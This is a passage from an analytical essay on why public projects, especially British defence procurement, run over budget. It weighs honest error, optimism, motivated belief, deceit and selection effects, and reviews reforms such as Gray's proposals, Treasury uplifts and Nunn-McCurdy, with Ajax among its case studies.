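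The army was under similar pressure to protect money already in the budget when it developed its infantry vehicle. After the defence secretary cancelled the army's Future Combat Systems in 2009, the army used the programme's resources to start on a new vehicle. From the start, the army's engineers and the interested firms calculated that the requirements would produce a vehicle of 50 to 70 tons, compared with 30 tons for the one it was replacing. Reviewers raised the problem with senior officers, but the army, under pressure to keep the funds, awarded two design contracts. The army cancelled the vehicle four years later because it was too big and heavy.

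The helmet is weaker evidence. The army and Marine Corps expected to have it within about a year, but it took four years to reach full production and cost three times as much as existing helmets. The services had not fully tested the new material, but they had good reason to hurry because troops urgently needed protection against rifle fire. Mortlock and Dew describe no rival estimate that the services ignored.

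All three efforts ran into serious trouble, and Mortlock and Dew did not compare them with programmes that went well, where planners may have been just as optimistic. They call their data "circumstantial". Their account gets some support from 2015 testimony they cite by the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress. It said that the system gives programme managers reasons to write plans that will win approval rather than plans they can carry out. Like Gray, the auditors placed the problem with the people who prepare the case, and they had no contracts to win. Under American law, large cost growth can end a programme, but in the missile's case the warning came before approval.

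Evidence of buyer complicity is strongest where a named person or office had a more accurate estimate before the decision. Studies that only compare estimates with final costs provide the weakest evidence.

| Field | Who gained from the flattering figure | Who had a better one | Evidence of buyer complicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport projects in many countries | Promoters, local politicians and builders | Some American planners, by their own account | Moderate: direct admissions, but from a few schemes |
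| Norwegian public projects | Local groups and sponsors who did not have to pay | Usually nobody identified | Weak: large early growth, but few signs of intent |
| British public service contracts | Ministers and officials who wanted speed or savings, and the winning bidders | The NHS at Yarl's Wood, and staff who doubted the opening date | Moderate: specific cases, but no measure of how common they are |
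| East Coast rail franchise | The Department for Transport at first, and the winning bidder | The department could have used GNER's results | Weak to moderate: a warning was available, but its use is unknown |
| American weapons programmes | The armed services and their programme managers | The Pentagon's independent estimators, for the missile | Strong that the approver had a higher figure, weaker on why it did not prevail |

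## Error, self-deception or deceit

An overrun shows that an estimate was too low, but not why. The people who produced the estimate may have made an honest mistake, believed what suited them, or lied. Or the estimates may have been sound on average, and the approvers happened to choose the ones that were too low. The reason matters because a complicit buyer must have had a better figure or been able to get one. Someone who lies about the cost of an armoured vehicle already has a better figure, and someone who fools himself could get one by looking up what earlier vehicles cost. But if the whole error came from an engine nobody had built before, there may have been no better figure to find.

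### The argument for deceit

Bent Flyvbjerg, who led the 2002 study of 258 transport projects, makes the best-known case for deceit. He argues that honest errors would produce overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink with practice, whereas these estimates stayed too low for 70 years.

Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, also compares forecast and actual use for 208 road and rail projects in 14 countries. The errors in the road traffic forecasts look like honest mistakes. Half of the forecasts missed by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high. By contrast, nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, and passenger numbers averaged 51% below forecast. If forecasting were simply difficult, the rail errors should have gone in both directions too. But deceit does not easily explain the road figures. Roads cost 20% more than estimated on average, and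 a promoter willing to understate a road's cost would presumably exaggerate its traffic as well.

Sincere optimism would also produce one-sided errors. Flyvbjerg rejects this explanation, arguing that a whole profession would have learned better in 70 years. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people learn only from mistakes they hear about. A British defence official who changed jobs every two years or so could retire without finding out how wrong his estimates had been.

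Better evidence comes from interviews that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi held in 2004 with officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. One local planner said that planners often know the real cost but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that "high costs reduce the chances of national funding". A project manager said that many consultants had an incentive to keep doubtful projects going until the business case was through. The planner's account meets all the conditions for buyer complicity, because the local authority gained, the planner had a more accurate figure, and the lower one went forward.

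Flyvbjerg concludes that these interviews, together with Martin Wachs's American ones, disprove the idea that technical error or optimism explains low estimates where political pressure is high. That goes too far, because the interviews show that some planners withheld better figures, but not how many of the 258 projects had low estimates for that reason.

### The attack on the 2002 study

In 2018, the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published an article that called the study's conclusions "fake news". They argued that error and lying were not the only possible explanations for overruns, which they attributed mainly to complexity and changes in scope. They said no evidence supported the claims about delusion and deception, and they thought the sample was unrepresentative. They also argued that researchers should measure overruns from the contract price, which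 would make the overruns look smaller.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), and their argument about baselines is stronger. The contract price is the right baseline for judging a builder, but the people deciding whether to build have to decide before that price exists. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also acknowledged that the real decision often comes much earlier than the formal one, and that overruns measured from the real decision are usually much larger.

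They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative but argued that this made the overruns look too small, since managers of bad projects have reason to keep their figures private. Later data sets of 806 and 2,062 projects gave similar results. Love himself had earlier found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, even measuring from the contract.

The reply also casts doubt on Terrill and Danks's Australian study, which Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had cited as evidence that most projects finish close to their announced cost. Terrill and Danks had no early cost figures for 68% of the projects and assumed that none of those had overrun early. They also removed 56 outliers from a set of 542 projects. The median overrun of zero therefore depends partly on their assumptions.

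The two sides disagree less about causes than their language suggests. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that changes of scope, bad weather and awkward ground raise costs, but argue that planners know such things happen and could allow for them. If the army usually asks for changes after approval, an estimate with no money for them is too low, even if nobody could have predicted a particular request, such as better radios. This is a good answer to anyone who offers scope changes as an excuse, but it leaves open whether the planner forgot to allow for changes, hoped there would be none this time, or left the money out on purpose.

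Flyvbjerg and colleagues denied ever presenting error and lying as mutually exclusive, and quoted their 2009 statement that delusion and deception are "complementary rather than alternative explanations". This position is sensible but milder than the 2002 study, which rejected sincere optimism as an explanation and concluded that lying best explained the figures, so the critics' complaint about the original article was fair on this point.

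In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued that the evidence for the psychological explanation rested on methodological artefacts. Andalib and Mills (2026), in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, found researchers still divided. Of the 108 journal articles they reviewed from the previous decade, 61% relied on asking people for their opinions, mostly about what causes overruns. Such surveys are poor evidence about deceit, because a planner who understated a cost can blame the overrun on a change in scope.

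Andalib and Mills suggest that bias and misrepresentation, if they matter, do so mainly in the early phase, before anyone has fully defined the project. In one of their examples, the Oslo opera house, the first estimate left out the cost of rebuilding the surrounding roads. The authorities later rebuilt them as a separate project, which cost more than the opera house. There may have been a proper administrative reason to separate the two, but a politician deciding whether to build an opera house would have wanted both figures.

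### Sincere belief in a convenient figure

Smith's idea of motivated belief explains how one-sided errors could last for decades without anyone lying. If officials' pay and promotion depend on believing that "this time will be different", they have an incentive to believe it. Suppose the last three armoured vehicles all went over budget. An official who wants a fourth remembers that one had a poor contractor, another had an untried gun, and the army kept changing its mind about the third. Each excuse may be true, but he would not look as hard for the luck that kept another vehicle on budget.

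If low estimates stopped helping the army to win approval, motivated beliefs about cost should become more accurate, while ordinary optimism bias would continue.

People can ignore a better figure that they already have. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own guess. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. A ministry with a higher estimate in its files may be in the same position as that expert, so the file does not prove that the official who put forward the lower figure was lying.

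In *Performers, trackers, lemmings and the lost* (2011), Kutsch, Maylor and colleagues at Cranfield School of Management tried to study optimism without the motives for deceit. They had 28 teams of six business students, all with at least three years' work experience, plan and run the simulated construction of a warehouse at a fixed price. The teams had no approver to persuade and nothing to gain from an inflated forecast.

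Tutors taught the planning methods and checked that each team could use them. The teams knew the wages, material prices and delivery times in advance, and only the pace of the work was uncertain. Over about 20 rounds of 15 minutes, each team made its decisions, forecast its final profit and received a progress report.

The teams forecast an average profit of £97,000 but made less than £25,000. Because profit is the difference between price and cost, a modest error in cost can remove most of it, so these figures do not mean that the teams underestimated costs by three quarters. The researchers sorted the teams by how their forecasts changed.

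| Group | Teams | Forecasts during the project |
|---|---|---|
| Performers | 7 | Finished above their first forecast or less than 20% below it |
| Trackers | 7 | Lowered their forecasts steadily, but still expected too much |
| Lemmings | 11 | Stayed near the first forecast until late, then cut it sharply |
| Lost | 3 | Stopped forecasting once they saw that they would miss the target |

Gray found that overruns tend to appear late in a project. The "lemmings" suggest that this can happen even when teams are not hiding bad news. These 11 student teams had no reason to hide anything, but they kept their forecasts high for most of the project, and two raised them after disappointing results.

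The planning tools seem to have made matters worse. Teams spent hours on detailed spreadsheets and then trusted them. When something did not go to plan, they tended to revise the plan without asking what else might go wrong. One student said the team's model had "looked foolproof to start with".

This is good evidence that sincere people can make large, lasting optimistic errors. It does not test motivated belief as Smith describes it, since no team gained from a high forecast. A closer test would have half the teams compete for funding based on their forecasts, and measure whether those teams privately believed higher figures than the others.

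The students also lacked a useful figure, the average profit of about £10,000 made by teams in earlier years. The researchers suggested giving it to half the teams in a future study. DE&S was similarly short of data for comparing projects.

### Choosing the lowest of several honest estimates

Overruns can occur even if nobody is optimistic. Suppose five designs for the armoured vehicle would each cost exactly £100m, and a different team estimates the cost of each. The teams make random errors, as likely to be high as low, with a standard deviation of £20m, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between £80m and £120m. The board chooses the design with the lowest estimate.

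The lowest of five estimates will be about £77m on average, so the typical overrun is around 30%. If the board chooses from ten designs, the lowest estimate averages £69m and the overrun is around 44%. Every team was honest and the estimates are right on average, but the board picked the design with the lowest estimate, which was lowest only because of its error.

| Designs to choose from | Lowest estimate, errors of £10m | Overrun | Lowest estimate, errors of £20m | Overrun |
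|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £92m | 9% | £83m | 20% |
| 5 | £88m | 13% | £77m | 30% |
| 10 | £85m | 18% | £69m | 44% |

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimiser's curse" in 2006. It is weaker when the options' true values differ, because a good option can then be chosen on its merits. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for a choice among three options. With estimating errors of £20m and options of equal true value, the chosen one disappoints by an average of £17m. If the true values are £20m apart, the average disappointment is £11m and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are £40m apart, the figures are £4m and 92%. A simulation error in the original article had made the average disappointment for true values £20m apart less than half the correct amount.

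The curse weakens Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors should fall equally on both sides. That is true of all the estimates planners make, but researchers can calculate overruns only for projects that somebody chose to build. If governments always chose the lowest estimate among three equal options, it would be too low unless all three were too high. That would happen seven times out of eight (87.5%), close to the 86% of projects that overran in the 2002 study. The average overrun would be 20%, compared with 28% in the study.

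The match depends on choosing the number three, and governments seldom choose on cost alone. But one-sided errors clearly do not rule out honest estimating, even over 70 years, because the selection effect would last as long as the estimates remained uncertain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculated a probability of under one in a thousand that chance errors would be so lopsided, but that figure applies to projects that nobody had selected for looking cheap.

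Selection does not excuse the buyer, however, because a ministry can see that its chosen projects keep overrunning and could correct for it. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by lukeprog, explains the remedy Smith and Winkler proposed, which is to combine each estimate with what the chooser already knew, giving less weight to less certain estimates.

Suppose that comparable vehicles cost £120m on average, with a standard deviation of £15m. A proven design has an estimate of £110m with a likely error of £5m, and a new design has an estimate of £100m with a likely error of £20m. The weight on each estimate is 15² / (15² + likely error²), which gives 90% for the proven design and 36% for the new one. The rest goes to the £120m average. The corrected figures are £111m for the proven design and £113m for the new one, so the proven design is the cheaper choice. Without the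 correction, the board would favour the design whose cost it knew less about, which in defence will often be the one with the newer technology.

### How to tell the explanations apart

All these explanations except honest error predict that approved projects will usually overrun. They differ on what the estimators privately believed, which projects should have the lowest estimates, and what independent estimators would find if they examined the projects the board rejected.

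| Explanation | What the estimator privately expects | Where estimates should be too low | Independent estimate of a rejected project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The stated figure | Nowhere in particular | As likely to be lower as higher |
| Optimism bias | The stated figure | Everywhere, even where nobody gains | Usually higher |
| Motivated belief | The stated figure | Where a low figure helps the estimator | Usually higher |
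| Deceit | A higher figure | Where a low figure helps and checks are weak | Usually higher |
| Selection | The stated figure | Where many projects compete and costs are uncertain | Usually slightly lower |

The last column suggests a test that a ministry could run without building anything. In the example with five designs, the four that the board rejects have an average estimate of about £106m, although each would cost £100m. If independent estimators examined a sample of rejected projects and found that their estimates were also too low, selection could not be the whole explanation.

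A higher independent estimate of an approved project is weaker evidence of deceit than it seems. A fresh estimate of the winning design would average £100m, 30% above the approved figure, even though everyone was honest. The Pentagon's independent estimate for the Joint Common Missile was 42% above the services' figure. Selection could produce a gap of that size, so the services' lower figure does not show that they lied. But the approving official had the higher figure before the decision and could have acted on it, whatever the cause of the gap.

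Examining incentives can distinguish optimism from motivated belief and deceit. Andalib and Mills cite several studies that found larger overruns in election periods. Ordinary optimism should not vary with elections, but a politician who wants to open a railway before a vote has a reason to believe or state a low figure. This evidence is imperfect, because rushing work before an election can raise the cost of a project whose estimate was sound.

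Only private evidence, such as the British planner's admission, can distinguish motivated belief from deceit. Buyer complicity is easier to establish because it does not depend on whether anyone believed the estimates.

### Whether low estimates do any good

Some people argue that low estimates are useful, however they arise. The economist Albert Hirschman made the best-known version of this argument in 1967, after studying development projects. He thought that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. If they saw only the difficulties clearly, they would turn down projects that would have succeeded. Instead, they discover the difficulties after they have committed themselves, and then find solutions they could not have foreseen. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand".

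The Sydney Opera House is perhaps the best example of a project that an honest estimate might well have stopped. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that its promoters lied to get it built and that it cost 1,400% more than the estimate. It is also one of the most admired buildings in the world.

But one magnificent building doesn't show how projects usually turn out. Hirschman had based his argument on 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later tested it on a much larger number, and found that projects that cost more than expected rarely brought greater benefits than expected. More often, planners had been too hopeful about both costs and benefits.

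Lavagnon Ika, a scholar of project management, defended Hirschman with a study of 161 projects. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, objected that he had relied on project supervisors' memories of how well their projects had gone, which the supervisors rated from one to seven. They also objected that he counted four or more as success, so random answers would have made 57% of the projects successful. These objections are serious, but Ika's ratings could reflect the unforeseen benefits that interested Hirschman, which a comparison of forecast and actual benefits may miss. A forecast of ticket sales, for example, would not have captured what the opera house did for Sydney's reputation.

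Even if the hiding hand sometimes helps, it makes it harder to choose well between projects. Suppose one vehicle would be worth £120m to the army and cost £140m, but its sponsor estimates the cost at £100m. Another would be worth £125m and has an honest estimate of £110m. The first seems to offer a gain of £20m and the second £15m, so the board chooses the first and the army loses £20m. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the un-fittest", because the projects with the most understated costs look best on paper.

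Hirschman's argument also depends on planners being unaware of the difficulties ahead. It might excuse a planner who honestly failed to foresee a problem with the engine, but it does not excuse a sponsor who has an estimate of £140m and tells the board £100m. The sponsor knows about the difficulties and is hiding them from the people who must decide whether they are worth facing.

The Cold War argument that Gray reported, about deterrence and keeping options open, defends an overfull plan rather than a low estimate for one project. It makes some sense, because nobody knows which weapons a country will need in 15 years, and it can be worth spending a little on several designs before choosing one.

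A ministry can keep its options open with accurate estimates. It could fund early work on three vehicles, record what each would cost, and say openly that it will buy only one. Even if deterrence requires an enemy to overestimate Britain's future forces, the Investment Approvals Board does not need to underestimate their cost. An option is also valuable only if its owner can decline it. The ministry hardly ever cancelled a project after Initial Gate, so it was already committed to most of its supposed options, and it paid for them by delaying others.

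## Checks on the buyer and how they have worked

A ministry stops being complicit in a low estimate if it no longer gains from the figure, or if it acts on a better one. Most of the checks governments have placed on themselves aim for one of these outcomes. An independent estimate achieves neither by itself. If the ministry's analysts put the armoured vehicle at £125m and the board still approves it at £100m without giving a reason, the ministry is more complicit than before, because it can no longer say it did not know.

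### Gray's package

Gray wanted ministers to adopt his recommendations together because he expected an obstacle removed at one point to reappear at the next. Five of the recommendations directly concern the buyer's part in low estimates.

| Gray's proposal | Condition of complicity it removes | What happened after 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Base every business case on independent estimates | Not acting on a better figure | The ministry has an independent costing service but can plan on lower figures |
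| Enter projects in the plan at their 90% estimates until Main Gate | Gaining from a low figure | Not adopted as the normal practice |
| Publish a ten-year plan that an accounting firm has audited | Not acting on a better figure | Partly adopted: a yearly plan from 2012, which the National Audit Office reviewed |
| Make the permanent secretary legally answerable for the plan | Gaining from a low figure | No new legal duty, though each large project has a named owner |
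| Keep project leaders in post for at least four years | Gaining from a low figure | Short postings continued |

Under the first proposal, DE&S would have had to base each business case on independent estimates and statistical comparisons with earlier equipment, and the board would have rejected any case that used other figures. This requirement matters more than the estimates themselves, because Gray had found that the ministry already had some and did not use them. A sponsor could still influence the estimators' assumptions, for example by describing a new engine as proven.

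The 90% rule would have put the invented vehicle in the plan at £130m instead of £100m. The sponsor would have gained less by lowering the 50% figure, because the plan would no longer use it. The rule could reserve too much money across many projects. If the ministry had 40 such projects and their costs varied independently, the plan would hold £5.2bn, although about £4.3bn would be enough nine times out of ten. However, if costs grew by the average that Gray measured, the 40 projects would cost £5.7bn, which is more than the plan would hold.

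The rule also depends on an honest range. A sponsor who wants the vehicle in the plan at a low price can press for a 90% estimate of £110m, which is harder to challenge than a low central figure because few people have a strong opinion about the worst case. The ministry already had this problem, as its projects met their supposedly 90% certain delivery dates only about half the time.

Gray's other proposals were meant to ensure that a low estimate would have consequences for somebody. A permanent secretary with a legal duty to balance the plan could cite the law when refusing an admiral's request. A project leader who stayed for four years would have to deal with some of the problems that a low estimate caused. But four years is only a quarter of a 16-year project, and a leader who stays longer also has more time to defend the original figure.

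The ministry accepted much of this in principle. Wired-Gov reported that it responded with an eight-point plan that included a defence review after the next election, an affordable equipment plan and a new sub-committee of the Defence Board. In the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Strategy for Acquisition Reform*, the minister Lord Drayson conceded that earlier reforms had focused on how the ministry managed individual projects. Gray became head of DE&S.

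Gray had also suggested that if DE&S could not improve within a year, a private firm should run it. The ministry eventually shelved that idea and gave DE&S some freedom over pay instead, according to Civil Service World's *MoD drafts in ex-defence equipment chief Bernard Gray to review procurement*. The article also reports that overruns fell from £4bn to £50m under Gray. If these were overruns against Main Gate budgets, the fall suggests much better control of the build, but the figures leave out cost growth before Main Gate.

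### The Equipment Plan

In 2012 the ministry published its first Equipment Plan, a ten-year forecast of its spending on buying and supporting equipment. The defence secretary invited the National Audit Office to examine the plan's assumptions, which it did every year. This was close to what Gray had asked for, but the auditors did not test the accuracy of the ministry's data, and no official faced a penalty if the plan proved unaffordable. Gray had wanted something like the "going concern" test for company directors, with serious sanctions for failing it.

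The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2021 to 2031* (2022) describes the first decade. The 2010 defence review abolished several capabilities, which helped bring spending into line with the budget. The 2015 review reversed many of those cuts, and the plan became harder to afford. The ministry responded by postponing spending, as it had in Gray's time.

In 2020 the government gave defence £16.5bn over four years on top of its usual increases. The ten-year equipment budget rose by a quarter, to £238bn, and the ministry declared the plan affordable for the first time in four years, with £4.3bn to spare. But the Cost Assurance and Analysis Service, the ministry's independent estimators, had examined projects that made up 58% of the plan's costs and expected them to cost £7.6bn more than the plan allowed. Project teams had identified a further £4.2bn of costs that were not in the plan.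 Excluding £0.4bn counted in both figures, the extra costs total £11.4bn, which would turn the surplus into a shortfall of about £7bn.

Some of that might never have been spent. The ministry could have bought less, and the Treasury might have paid for £2.6bn of cost growth on the new nuclear submarines. But the ministry had a better estimate and kept planning with a lower one. Unlike in 2009, the auditors published the higher figure, so Parliament could see it.

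The ministry also reduced the plan's cost by £12bn because it expected projects to run late. This is reasonable in principle, since late projects push spending beyond the tenth year. But it makes delay look like a saving, even though delay can raise a project's cost. The ministry expected that postponing new Chinook helicopters by three years would add £295m to their cost. In earlier years the auditors had criticised the lack of evidence for these reductions, but they found that the navy's method had since improved.

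*Public Accounts Committee gives UK MoD’s Equipment Plan a Mauling* (Felstead), on the committee's report of April 2023, describes the next plan, for 2022 to 2032, which again showed a surplus. The ministry expected to be £2.6bn short over the first seven years and £5.2bn in surplus over the last three, by which time most of the people who wrote the plan would have moved on. The independent estimators thought costs could be at least £5bn higher. The ministry had also left out up to £2.1bn of inflation that it had already identified, which would have used up most of the overall £2.6bn surplus.

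The committee said "optimism bias" was affecting the ministry's planning. According to Army Technology, James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, replied on 19 May 2023 that he did not recognise the claim that the procurement system was broken. He said most programmes were on or ahead of time and budget. That fits the ministry's cost figures for completed programmes, but the plan as a whole can still be short of money, because the total also depends on a few very large programmes and on savings that nobody has yet worked out how to make.

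### Ajax

Sheldon's *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023) describes how optimism worked inside one programme, Ajax, a family of 589 armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the army. In 2014 the ministry put back the expected date of first use by three years, to July 2020 (National Audit Office, *The Ajax programme*, 2022). It was estimated to have a 50% chance of meeting that date. The ministry's permanent secretary, Lovegrove (2020), later gave December 2022 as the date it had a 90% chance of meeting.

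The ministry renegotiated the contract in 2018 and 2019, and by the end of the renegotiation DE&S expected the vehicles to be ready in September 2021. Officials kept the July 2020 date but reduced the number and capability of the vehicles needed to meet it. A December 2018 note to the Investment Approvals Committee, the approving body, did not clearly state the new definition of readiness or the later forecast date.

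In July 2019 the army's programme director told the programme's senior responsible owner that it had only a 30% chance of meeting even the reduced target on time. By September the director had lowered that to 10%. Reports to the ministry's head office still described the target as "challenging" but "achievable". Early in 2020 a DE&S manager revealed that eight of the 11 critical milestones due in 2019 were incomplete and that no vehicles had arrived. The ministry's finance director concluded that neither version of the target was possible.

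These facts come close to the most serious degree of buyer complicity, except that the estimate was of a date rather than a cost. The army wanted the programme to stay on course, and its own team had a better estimate than the one the approver received. Sheldon found no evidence of misconduct, and thought that overwork, rivalry between organisations and a "can do" attitude helped to keep bad news from senior people. He also acknowledged that the pandemic made it harder to tell why work was late.

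Ajax also had a senior responsible owner, the named accountable official that reformers had asked for. The owner was supposed to be the single point of accountability but had several other jobs, had little influence over the work on the vehicle itself, and could not add staff. DE&S sometimes settled important questions without consulting the owner. An official in that position can be blamed for a low estimate without having the power to correct it.

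Technical advice failed in a similar way. Specialists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research agency, raised safety and technical concerns from 2018 to 2020 that DE&S did not resolve to their satisfaction. DE&S also discouraged them from taking technical concerns directly to the army's safety team. RUSI's *Lessons from the Ajax Programme* argues that a government without its own expertise has to rely on what companies say they can do. In this case the ministry had at least some of that expertise, but its experts could not make anyone act on their advice.

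Lovegrove admitted in October 2020 that "a degree of optimism bias" had affected the schedule, and said that the ministry was seeking to move the target to June 2021. The programme missed that date too, and ministers did not declare the vehicles ready until November 2025, more than five years after the 50% date. Planning on the 90% estimate, as Gray had advised for costs, would have reduced the error to almost three years.

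The declaration was premature. Soldiers on an exercise later that month reported symptoms of noise and vibration injuries, and the army halted the exercise. The project specialist Jonathan Simcock then reviewed the programme for the ministry. His report came out on 30 November 2026, and *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) quotes it at length. Simcock found many of the shortcomings that Sheldon had described, although the programme's whole leadership had changed in the meantime. This supports Gray's view that the problem lies in the system more than in particular people.

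The day before the declaration, the defence minister Luke Pollard asked five senior people for reassurance about safety: the senior responsible owner, three army commanders and the national armaments director, who oversees defence buying. All five came from the side that wanted the vehicle or the side that was buying it. According to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), Simcock found optimism bias but no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers.

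### From the Equipment Plan to the Defence Investment Plan

The ministry stopped publishing the Equipment Plan before it was clear whether yearly criticism would improve it. In the last one, for 2023 to 2033, forecast costs exceeded the budget by £16.9bn, the largest deficit since the plans began. At a hearing in April 2025, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee complained that the ministry had gone a second year in a row without publishing a plan, and called this an unacceptable loss of transparency.

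David Williams, the permanent secretary, replied that the ministry could not set out its investments until a defence review was finished. This was a fair point, because any plan would soon have been out of date, but it left the auditors with no new plan to examine when the gap was largest. Williams promised to return to regular publication but did not commit to the same format. When the MP Clive Betts asked whether the extra money for defence would simply fill the £16.9bn gap, Williams said he could allay that concern only "to an extent".

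In February 2024 Cartlidge announced an Integrated Procurement Model, under which ministers would get a second opinion from experts, such as the ministry's scientists, before a programme started. The second opinion gives approvers a better figure but does not oblige them to use it. The forces would also accept simpler equipment sooner and improve it later, as Gray had recommended. The next government created the post of national armaments director. At the time of the 2025 hearing, Andy Start held the post on an acting basis while still running DE&S, so it did not yet provide an independent check on the buying organisation.

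The Defence Investment Plan finally appeared on 30 June 2026 (Hill, *In data*, 2026). The government promised £15bn of new funding (Prime Minister's Office, *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces*, 2026). The headline figure of £298bn covers defence spending between 2026 and 2030, a shorter period than the old ten-year plan. The most expensive years of a large project often come later. In October, Army Technology's *The UK Defence Investment Plan remains unclear* (2026) still described the government's intentions as unclear.

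The first awkward test came five months after publication, when Pollard announced another £2.2bn for Ajax alongside Simcock's report. This took the total to £8.5bn (Lynch, 2026, *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*), or about £14m for each vehicle (Thomas, 2026, *British Army’s Ajax cost now exceeds £14m per vehicle*). Not all of the £2.2bn is an overrun, because most of it pays for maintaining and operating the vehicles, which Pollard said the ministry had "always planned and provisioned".

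Ben Obese-Jecty, the opposition's defence spokesman, said that the Defence Investment Plan had not accounted for the money. Both men could be right if the ministry had set the money aside under a general heading for support, but then a reader of the plan could not have worked out what Ajax was going to cost.

### The Treasury's uplifts

The Treasury's guidance tells departments to increase early estimates by a percentage based on past overruns, so that approvers act on a better figure even if nobody has criticised the original. The percentages come from a 2002 study of 50 large public projects that the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald did for the Treasury. In the study, projects bought in the conventional way cost an average of 47% more than their business cases estimated.

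The guidance gives a range for each type of project. For equipment and development, the type closest to an armoured vehicle, the uplift runs from 10% to 200%. The project team starts at the top and reduces the uplift as it deals with the usual causes of overruns, such as unproven technology or a weak business case. In simplified form:

uplift = 200% × (1 − share of the risk dealt with)

The uplift does not fall below 10%, however much of the risk the team claims to have dealt with. The table applies the formula to the vehicle's first estimate of £100m.

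| Share of the risk dealt with | Uplift | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200% | £300m |
| 50% | 100% | £200m |
| 79% | 42% | £142m |
| 95% | 10% | £110m |

The formula gives the right answer if the team judges that it has dealt with 79% of the risk, but not if it claims 95%. Few approvers could tell which figure was justified, and the people choosing it often want the project to go ahead. Moran wanted to reduce their freedom to choose.

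A fixed uplift would be harder to manipulate, but it would penalise honest sponsors, as the flat 40% mark-up did. The ranges are also based on little evidence, since 50 projects across the guidance's six types is an average of about eight per type. The uplifts are probably most useful where a department builds many similar things, such as ordinary roads, and can check the percentages against its own results. New weapons are the hardest case, because the range is widest and the department has the fewest comparable projects.

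### The American 25% rule

The United States tries to reduce the gain from a low estimate by threatening to cancel the project. Under the Nunn-McCurdy rule, passed in 1982, the Pentagon must tell Congress when a major weapon's unit cost rises too far above its approved baseline. An increase of 25% over the current baseline, or 50% over the original one, is a critical breach. Congress added the test against the original baseline in 2006 because the Pentagon could avoid a breach by raising the current baseline as costs grew.

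After a critical breach, the law presumes that the programme will end. The defence secretary can save it by certifying that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new estimate is reasonable, that it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control the cost. These are good tests, and the fourth makes the Pentagon compare programmes, which Gray found British approvers did not do. But the Pentagon is judging its own programme after spending years and a great deal of money on it.

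The Sentinel nuclear missile is a recent example. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated its total cost at $141bn, 81% more than it had expected in 2020. It certified the programme as essential, withdrew the earlier approval for development and ordered a restructuring. The air force had to explain the overrun in public and produce a new plan, but the programme continued.

The Pentagon has occasionally cancelled programmes after a breach, including a naval missile defence system in 2001 and an army scout helicopter in 2008. The Government Accountability Office counted 47 programmes with breaches between 1997 and early 2011. To make low estimates unprofitable at the 42% threshold in the earlier example, the Pentagon would have had to cancel about 20 of them, and it cancelled far fewer. In Gray's international comparison, 96 American programmes were together 25% over their estimates in 2008, 26 years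 after the rule was introduced. The rule did not bring costs under control, though they might have grown even more without it.

It also applies too late to catch most early understatement. The American baseline is set at roughly the same point as Main Gate, when the invented vehicle was estimated to cost £127m. The final cost of £142m is 12% higher, which would not have breached any threshold. With the Initial Gate figure of £100m as the baseline, the vehicle would have reached a 25% breach before the board approved its construction, when cancelling it would have cost very little.

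### The French procurement agency

In France, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) manages weapons projects for all the armed services, and its engineers do not depend on an army or navy chief for promotion. They should therefore gain less from a low estimate than an officer who wants the weapon for his own service. European Security & Defence's *to be better equipped and better armed* (2021) puts the DGA's staff at more than 10,000. The agency also tests equipment and supervises engineering schools, so it can check a firm's technical claims itself.

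The Ministère des Armées, the French defence ministry, counted 6.9 million hours of expert work in the agency's technical centres in 2021, equivalent to about 4,300 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year. These staff help the buyer judge whether a proposed engine will work before anyone prices it, though they are not mainly cost estimators. The French agency both employs the engineers and runs the purchase, whereas the British scientists who warned DE&S about Ajax were outside the project.

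The second check is a multi-year military budget law, which the agency must follow when it orders equipment. Gray modeled his ten-year budget on it. A low estimate is less attractive to a sponsor who knows that the total is fixed and that the agency cancels projects that exceed their budgets, as Smith said it does.

The budget is less fixed than it sounds, because Parliament must vote the money each year and the finance ministry must release it. SLDinfo's *A New Head for the French Armaments Directorate* (2025) describes possible gaps between what the agency has ordered and what it can pay, with firms left waiting if officials stretch out the payments. Gray criticised the same use of delay in Britain. The law can also change before it expires. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 56* (2026) records evidence that the agency's head, Patrick Pailloux, gave in April 2026 on a bill to increase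 the 2024–2030 programme.

Gray's figures suggest that France did slightly better. French projects slipped by an average of 1.5 months in 2008. The largest British projects slipped by an average of six months, but the average across a wider group of 101 was only 1.9 months. Costs after the main decision grew by 0.2% that year in France and by 0.4% in the wider British group. The French figures were unaudited, and neither comparison covers the period before the main decision. The agency's independence from the services is probably still worth copying, since it directly addresses the sponsor's motive, but these figures don't show whether French first estimates were more honest than British ones.

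## Whether the argument applies to people who approve AI plans

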